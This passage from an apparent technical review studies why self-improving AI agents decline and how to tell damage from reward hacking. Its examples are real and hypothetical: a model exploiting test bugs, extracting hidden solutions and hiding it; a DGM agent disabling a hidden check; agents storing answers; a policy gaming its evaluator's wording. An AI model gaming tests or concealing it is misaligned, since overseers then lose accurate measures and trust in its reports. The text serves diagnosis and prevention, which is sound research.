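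### How labels change the result

Someone who has found an exploit still has to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 while estimating the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any publicly available model. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

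| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest figure is more than 20 times that. R&D World notes that METR had access to the model's raw reasoning. But even good evidence that the model cheated on an attempt can't show whether it would have solved the task honestly.

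Each rule for scoring cheated attempts makes a different assumption about whether the agent could have solved those tasks honestly. Suppose an agent attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on ten. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30 percent and assumes the agent could have solved none of those ten. Counting them as successes gives 80 percent and assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding them gives 60 percent and assumes the ten tasks were no harder than the rest. This last assumption is doubtful if agents cheat more on hard tasks, as Roth and colleagues found.

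The choice of rule can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose an agent's parent never cheated and had a time horizon of 20 hours. If the agent then produced the same results as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would appear to have got worse under the usual rule but much better under the other two. Counting cheats as failures also makes the start of exploitation look like damage, because the agent's recorded success rate falls even if its ability to do the tasks has not changed.

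## Remedies as tests of the diagnosis

When developers can't tell from scores, edits and reasoning traces what caused a decline, they can test for a possible cause by trying a remedy that works against only that cause. If the decline stops when they repair the scorer and change nothing else, the scorer was probably responsible.

### Why the remedies differ

Accumulated damage is in the agent itself. Developers can return to an earlier version, if they have kept an archive, or make it harder for harmful edits to survive by using smaller edits, selecting more reliably, and checking that an edit hasn't broken something that used to work.

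Reward hacking depends on a flaw in the scorer and can return as long as the flaw remains, so developers have to repair the scorer, isolate it from the agents or replace it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes repairing a benchmark by alternately attacking and fixing it. Isolation can be incomplete. For example, a DGM agent disabled a check even though the developers had hidden the check's code. AIDE² goes further by selecting agents on private grades, but Srikanth and colleagues did not show that this caused the fall in reward hacking.

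A remedy for the wrong cause can also mislead. Limiting the agent to smaller edits would not have stopped the DGM agent, because it only had to replace the lines that wrote the markers. Repairing the scorer does not fix broken tools, and it lowers the visible score of any agent that was exploiting the old scorer. Someone who didn't know about the repair could mistake that drop for new damage.

### Stronger selection on the same score

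If stronger selection removes harmful edits but also favors exploits, it should reduce damage and make hacking worse. A small calculation shows when this is true. Suppose edits lower true performance by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error in each score also has a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose also that 2 percent of edits contain an exploit that adds 20 points to the proxy score and lowers true performance by 10. Each generation, the developers keep the candidate with the highest score.

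| Candidates per generation | Expected change in true performance if no exploit exists | Chance that at least one candidate has the exploit | Expected change if the exploit exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2% | −1.2 |
| 4 | +1.2 | 8% | +0.3 |
| 10 | +2.3 | 18% | 0.0 |
| 20 | +3.0 | 33% | −1.3 |

More candidates always help when there is no exploit. When there is one, a little selection is better than none, but strong selection does more harm than good, because a larger group of candidates is more likely to include one that uses the exploit, and that candidate is almost always selected.

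Scoring each candidate several times is a safer remedy than adding candidates, because it reduces noise without giving the search more chances to find the exploit. If the developers score each of four candidates four times and average the results, the expected change rises from +1.2 to +1.8 points without the exploit, and from +0.3 to +0.8 with it.

Real runs support the first half of the claim only for abilities that affect the score. The DGM did much better with its archive and score-based choice of parents than without them. But Hintze summarizes his text-copying lineages as "what is selected adapts, the rest drifts", and stronger selection on the same score would not have protected the rest.

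The evidence that selection worsens hacking is mixed. A search that selected on visible scores chose the stored-answer C compiler over a real one. But selection can only spread an exploit that some candidate already has, and across SpecBench as a whole, Zhao and colleagues found that the search method mattered less than the model. Among the Codex runs, Autoresearch, which keeps the version with the best visible score, had the largest gap. With OpenCode, its gap was smaller than AIDE's and about the same as that of Linear, which doesn't select on the score.

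### Why an exploit returns after rollback

Rolling back to an agent without the exploit does not change the scorer. If 2 percent of edits contain the exploit, the exploit has a 64 percent chance of reappearing within 50 edits and an 87 percent chance within 100.

Rolling back too little has a similar effect in a lineage that changes its weights. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained could explain how to exploit its tests about 60 training steps before it began exploiting them regularly. A checkpoint saved between those two points would look honest but need little further training to start hacking.

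A decline that returns in the same form suggests an exploit, while one that returns through different edits suggests damage. If the decline doesn't return, the original may have come from an unlucky series of edits, or the exploit may be rare.

### Asking the agent to criticize its own work

Self-critique is meant to stop hacking without changing the scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the search sometimes paused while the model was shown its earlier programs, edits and scores and prompted to check whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If its answer was yes, its later prompts included the warning. The table gives the share of optimizations that improved the visible score but not the private one, averaged over three models.

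| When the model criticized its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, chosen at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, chosen at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, two of the four versions of self-critique reduced hacking, by 17 and 19 points. The 17-point fall came from self-critique after 15 percent of steps, and some of it may be luck, because there is no obvious reason for self-critique to work then but not after 10 or 20 percent. On ALE-Bench, self-critique had no consistent benefit, and the version that worked best on KernelBench had a hacking rate 21 points higher than without self-critique. The ALE-Bench rates come from only ten problems, with three attempts per model.

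Results on the two benchmarks may differ because only some problems are detectable from the model's history. A kernel that turns off gradients is visibly unsuitable for training, but a program that overfits to the visible test instances may look like any other good program, and the model never has access to the program's private score. This could explain why self-critique failed to help on ALE-Bench, but not why hacking rose.

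A fall in hacking after self-critique therefore suggests that the model could recognize some of its exploits. If hacking does not change, developers learn little, because the visible score still favors any exploit the model missed or ignored. As with AIDE²'s hacking rate, developers need to check that the number of real improvements has not fallen too.

### Wider visible tests

Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to SpecBench's visible suite, some about as hard as the held-out ones. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, it barely changed.

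The researchers conclude that wider tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked feedback, and can backfire when the work is too hard. Wider tests are therefore a useful check on an unfinished program, but they are less useful against stored answers, because an agent can store the answers to the new tests too.

Harder visible tests can narrow the gap between the visible and held-out scores by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better, so the held-out score matters more. The SQL result also comes from just 11 held-out tests, so 26 points is about three tests.

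### A small share of true answers

The clearest trial of a repaired scorer is Rentschler and Roberts's *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems without giving it the answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. In the main experiment, the model being trained was also the evaluator.

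Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as when training used true answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or calling it the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator tended to mark them correct.

Adding three other models as evaluators and averaging their judgments made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. Evaluators can therefore share a flaw, so agreement between a new evaluator and the old one doesn't rule out exploitation.

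Showing the evaluator the correct answer to 10 percent of the problems kept accuracy stable. With 1 percent, accuracy fell only slightly. Training still changed the weights at every step, so general damage from long training cannot explain the original collapse. The researchers suggest that a few known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting.

The logarithmic reward may also help explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose the evaluator gives a 95 percent chance of "Yes" to a correct solution and 99 percent to a persuasive wrong one, but only 0.01 percent to the wrong one when the evaluator can see the true answer. With true answers on 1 percent of problems, the average logarithmic reward is −0.05 for the correct solution and −0.10 for the wrong one. If the reward were the probability itself, the averages would be 0.95 and 0.98, and the wrong solution would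 still score higher. A small share of true answers might therefore not work as well with other reward formulas.

Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two evaluators whose weights never changed. In the majority-vote experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, however, fixing the labels at the start kept training stable. Unlike a fixed label, a fixed judge's verdict can still change with persuasive wording.

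Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping training early avoids the collapse without removing the weakness. The same is true of rolling back to the best checkpoint, since further training with the same evaluator could cause another collapse.

### Smaller edits and checks for breakage

In a second study, He tested two remedies for damage. The first restricted each edit to a single part of the agent. The second, regression screening, gave the editor up to three attempts and kept the first edited agent that scored at least as high as the original on a separate set of questions. The final scores came from questions that neither the editor nor the screening had used.

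Restricting edits to one part of the instructions had inconsistent effects. Compared with complete rewrites, these edits broke 0.6 percentage points fewer correct answers when Qwen3-4B revised its instructions, but 2.4 points more when Phi-4-mini did. Both differences are small compared with the effect of trivial changes, since altering only the spacing in the instructions changed Phi-4-mini's score by between −1.7 and +4.2 points.

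In an agent that answered questions about a shop by writing short programs, local edits broke about 5 percent of correct answers, while complete rewrites broke only 0.3 percent, partly because more than half of the rewrites changed nothing. But the local edits gained 11.2 points on unseen questions, compared with 4.4 for the rewrites. The comparison favored the local edits because the experiment directed the editor to the part at fault, and developers often don't know which part that is.

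For Phi-4-mini, screening reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong after an edit, from 14.0 to 9.6 percent for complete rewrites and from 15.0 to 7.9 percent for local edits, but it did not clearly raise accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, local edits with screening beat unscreened rewrites by 2.5 points. The gain came from instructions that contained a planted bad rule. With clean instructions, every method lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

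He also ran chains of eight edits with Qwen3-4B, keeping each edit only if the screening score did not drop. Chains that started from the instructions with the planted rule gained 14.5 points with complete rewrites and 13.3 with local edits, in both cases by removing the rule. Chains that started from the clean instructions gained 0.4 and 0.6 points, respectively.

The remedies thus worked best where there was one clear fault to remove. The clean instructions did not deteriorate over eight edits, as screening is meant to ensure, but there were no unscreened chains to show whether they would have deteriorated without it. Screening also rejects only edits that lower a score, so an edit that exploits a flaw in that score will pass.

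### Improvement without task scores

A more drastic remedy is to stop selecting on task scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that does this. In each generation, a language model proposes seven improvements to the current agent and implements each in a separate copy. The model then reads the seven versions, decides which changes are compatible, and combines those changes into one new agent. Automatic checks reject agents that don't run or that break basic rules, but no agent attempts a benchmark task until the run is over.

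The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and the HGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks. The DGM and the HGM used results on those tasks to guide their search. The table shows scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, including scores on two other benchmarks that none of the systems had used.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
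| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, but keeping the best-scoring of the seven versions | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

In the SWE-bench Pro column, the DGM and the HGM have proxy scores, which the winner's curse and overfitting can inflate, while ELITE has a held-out score. ELITE's shortfall of one to three points may therefore overstate how much performance is lost by ignoring task scores. On the other two benchmarks, the DGM and the HGM barely differed from the starting agent, so most of their gain seems to have been specific to the tasks that guided them. We can't tell from the scores how much of it was overfitting and how much, if any, was exploitation.

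Choosing the best-scoring version raised the SWE-bench Pro score and lowered the other two, as the theory of stronger selection predicts. But that version had only one run, and its 3-point loss on SWE-bench Verified could be chance.

Working without scores also has drawbacks. In the run that Ren and colleagues analyzed in detail, performance dropped twice, and ELITE had no way to detect it. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE reached 45.6 percent on SWE-bench Pro, versus the DGM's 50.0 percent. Without the automatic checks, ELITE's final agents scored 13 points lower than the starting agent on SWE-bench Verified and 19 points lower on Polyglot. No task score guided those runs, so reward hacking can't explain the losses, and damage is the obvious explanation.

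Developers can test the diagnosis by rerunning a declining lineage from the same ancestor without its scorer. If it still declines, its edits are doing harm even without selection on the score. If it doesn't, that selection probably contributed to the decline.

### Three lineages with the same loss

Suppose three coding lineages each start with an agent that solves 60 percent of the visible tasks and 58 percent of the held-out ones. All three edit only their scaffolds. The held-out tasks have a separate grader.

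| Lineage | Visible score | Held-out score | Proxy gap (points) | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 49% | 58% → 46% | 2 → 3 | Halves |
| B | 60% → 78% | 58% → 46% | 2 → 32 | Holds |
| C | 60% → 60% | 58% → 46% | 2 → 14 | Holds |

A has probably accumulated damage to abilities that the scorer tests, since a working exploit would have kept its visible score up. The fall in viability fits this but is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the DGM run with a fixed editor, viability fell by almost half while the best score rose.

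B is probably exploiting its scorer or overfitting to the visible tasks. Its scores alone don't show which.

C is the least certain. The simplest explanation is damage to abilities that the visible tests don't cover, as in Hintze's lineages, but an exploit could also be hiding a wider loss.

The following four-step procedure for checking these diagnoses combines methods from separate studies, none of which tested the whole procedure.

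The developers rescore the first and last agents of each lineage, running each agent four times on both suites. If randomness in the model's output gives a single score a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two four-run averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so a real fall of 12 points would be clear. If the first agent now averages 47 percent on the held-out tasks, its original 58 percent was lucky or something outside the lineage has changed, such as a software library. Either explanation would overturn the claim that the lineage got worse.

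Tests with a **fresh scorer** should introduce the new tasks and the new grader separately, because we can't tell from B's held-out score which of them exposed the problem. If B scores 77 percent on new tasks with the old grader but 46 percent with a new one, it has an exploit that works on the old grader regardless of the task. If it scores 46 percent on new tasks with either grader, its advantage is tied to the visible tasks, and someone has to read its solutions to tell stored answers from overfitting.

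A language model can help with the reading. Gabor and colleagues found that a model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, and that held-out tests added little. For A, the reader should look for correct answers in the wrong format, which would mean A had lost less ability than its scores suggest.

The developers can run the fresh scorer on every agent in the direct line from first to last. Accumulated damage in A should appear as a series of losses, with some recoveries. If the whole drop happened at one edit, A has a single serious fault, and the developers can undo that edit. In B, an exploit may appear as a sudden rise in the visible score with no rise in the fresh one. Overfitting is more likely to widen the gap between the two scores gradually, though an exploit that improves in stages could do the same.

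The developers put the ancestor's components, such as the instructions or the file-editing tool, back into the last agent one at a time and score it on both suites each time. The table gives invented results that would support the first diagnosis of each lineage.

| Agent | Visible score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 49% | 46% |
| A with its old instructions | 53% | 50% |
| A with its old file-editing tool | 54% | 51% |
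| B, unchanged | 78% | 46% |
| B with its old test-running tool | 61% | 56% |
| C, unchanged | 60% | 46% |
| C with its old instructions | 60% | 55% |

In A, each component recovers part of both scores. In B, one component accounts for most of the visible gain and most of the held-out loss, so the developers know which edits to read. In C, the old instructions restore lost abilities without affecting the visible score.

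Small recoveries are harder to interpret. As with libraries of bad skills, removing one fault may recover little if later parts repeat it, so the developers may have to restore components in pairs. An old component may also fail to work with newer code, which could look like evidence that the newer component was better. A lineage that changes its weights usually has no separate components to restore, so the developers have to compare checkpoints instead.

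### Results that would overturn each diagnosis

Besides a failure to reproduce the decline, each diagnosis has a result that would count strongly against it.

| Lineage | First diagnosis | Result that would overturn it | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accumulated damage to tested abilities | One edit accounts for the whole fall, and undoing it restores both scores | A single faulty edit |
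| B | Exploitation or overfitting | B beats its ancestor by a wide margin on new tasks with a new grader | Real improvement, and a fault in the held-out suite |
| C | Damage to untested abilities | Restoring one component raises the held-out score but lowers the visible score, and the edit turns out to target the scorer | An exploit that was hiding a loss |

The remedies can then further test the diagnosis. The developers start six new runs from the original ancestor, three with the old scorer and three with a repaired one. If the decline returns in all three runs with the old scorer and in none of the others, the scorer is the likely cause. If the scorer made no difference and three of the six runs declined by chance, those three would be the ones with the old scorer only one time in 20.

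Lineage A should decline with both the old scorer and the repaired one. Lineage B, if it is exploiting the scorer, should decline only with the old one. For C, the result depends on how the developers repair the scorer. If they add tests of the abilities that C lost, selection can start to protect those abilities, and the decline may stop even if there was never an exploit. To tell damage from exploitation in C, they would have to fix the suspected flaw without testing anything new.
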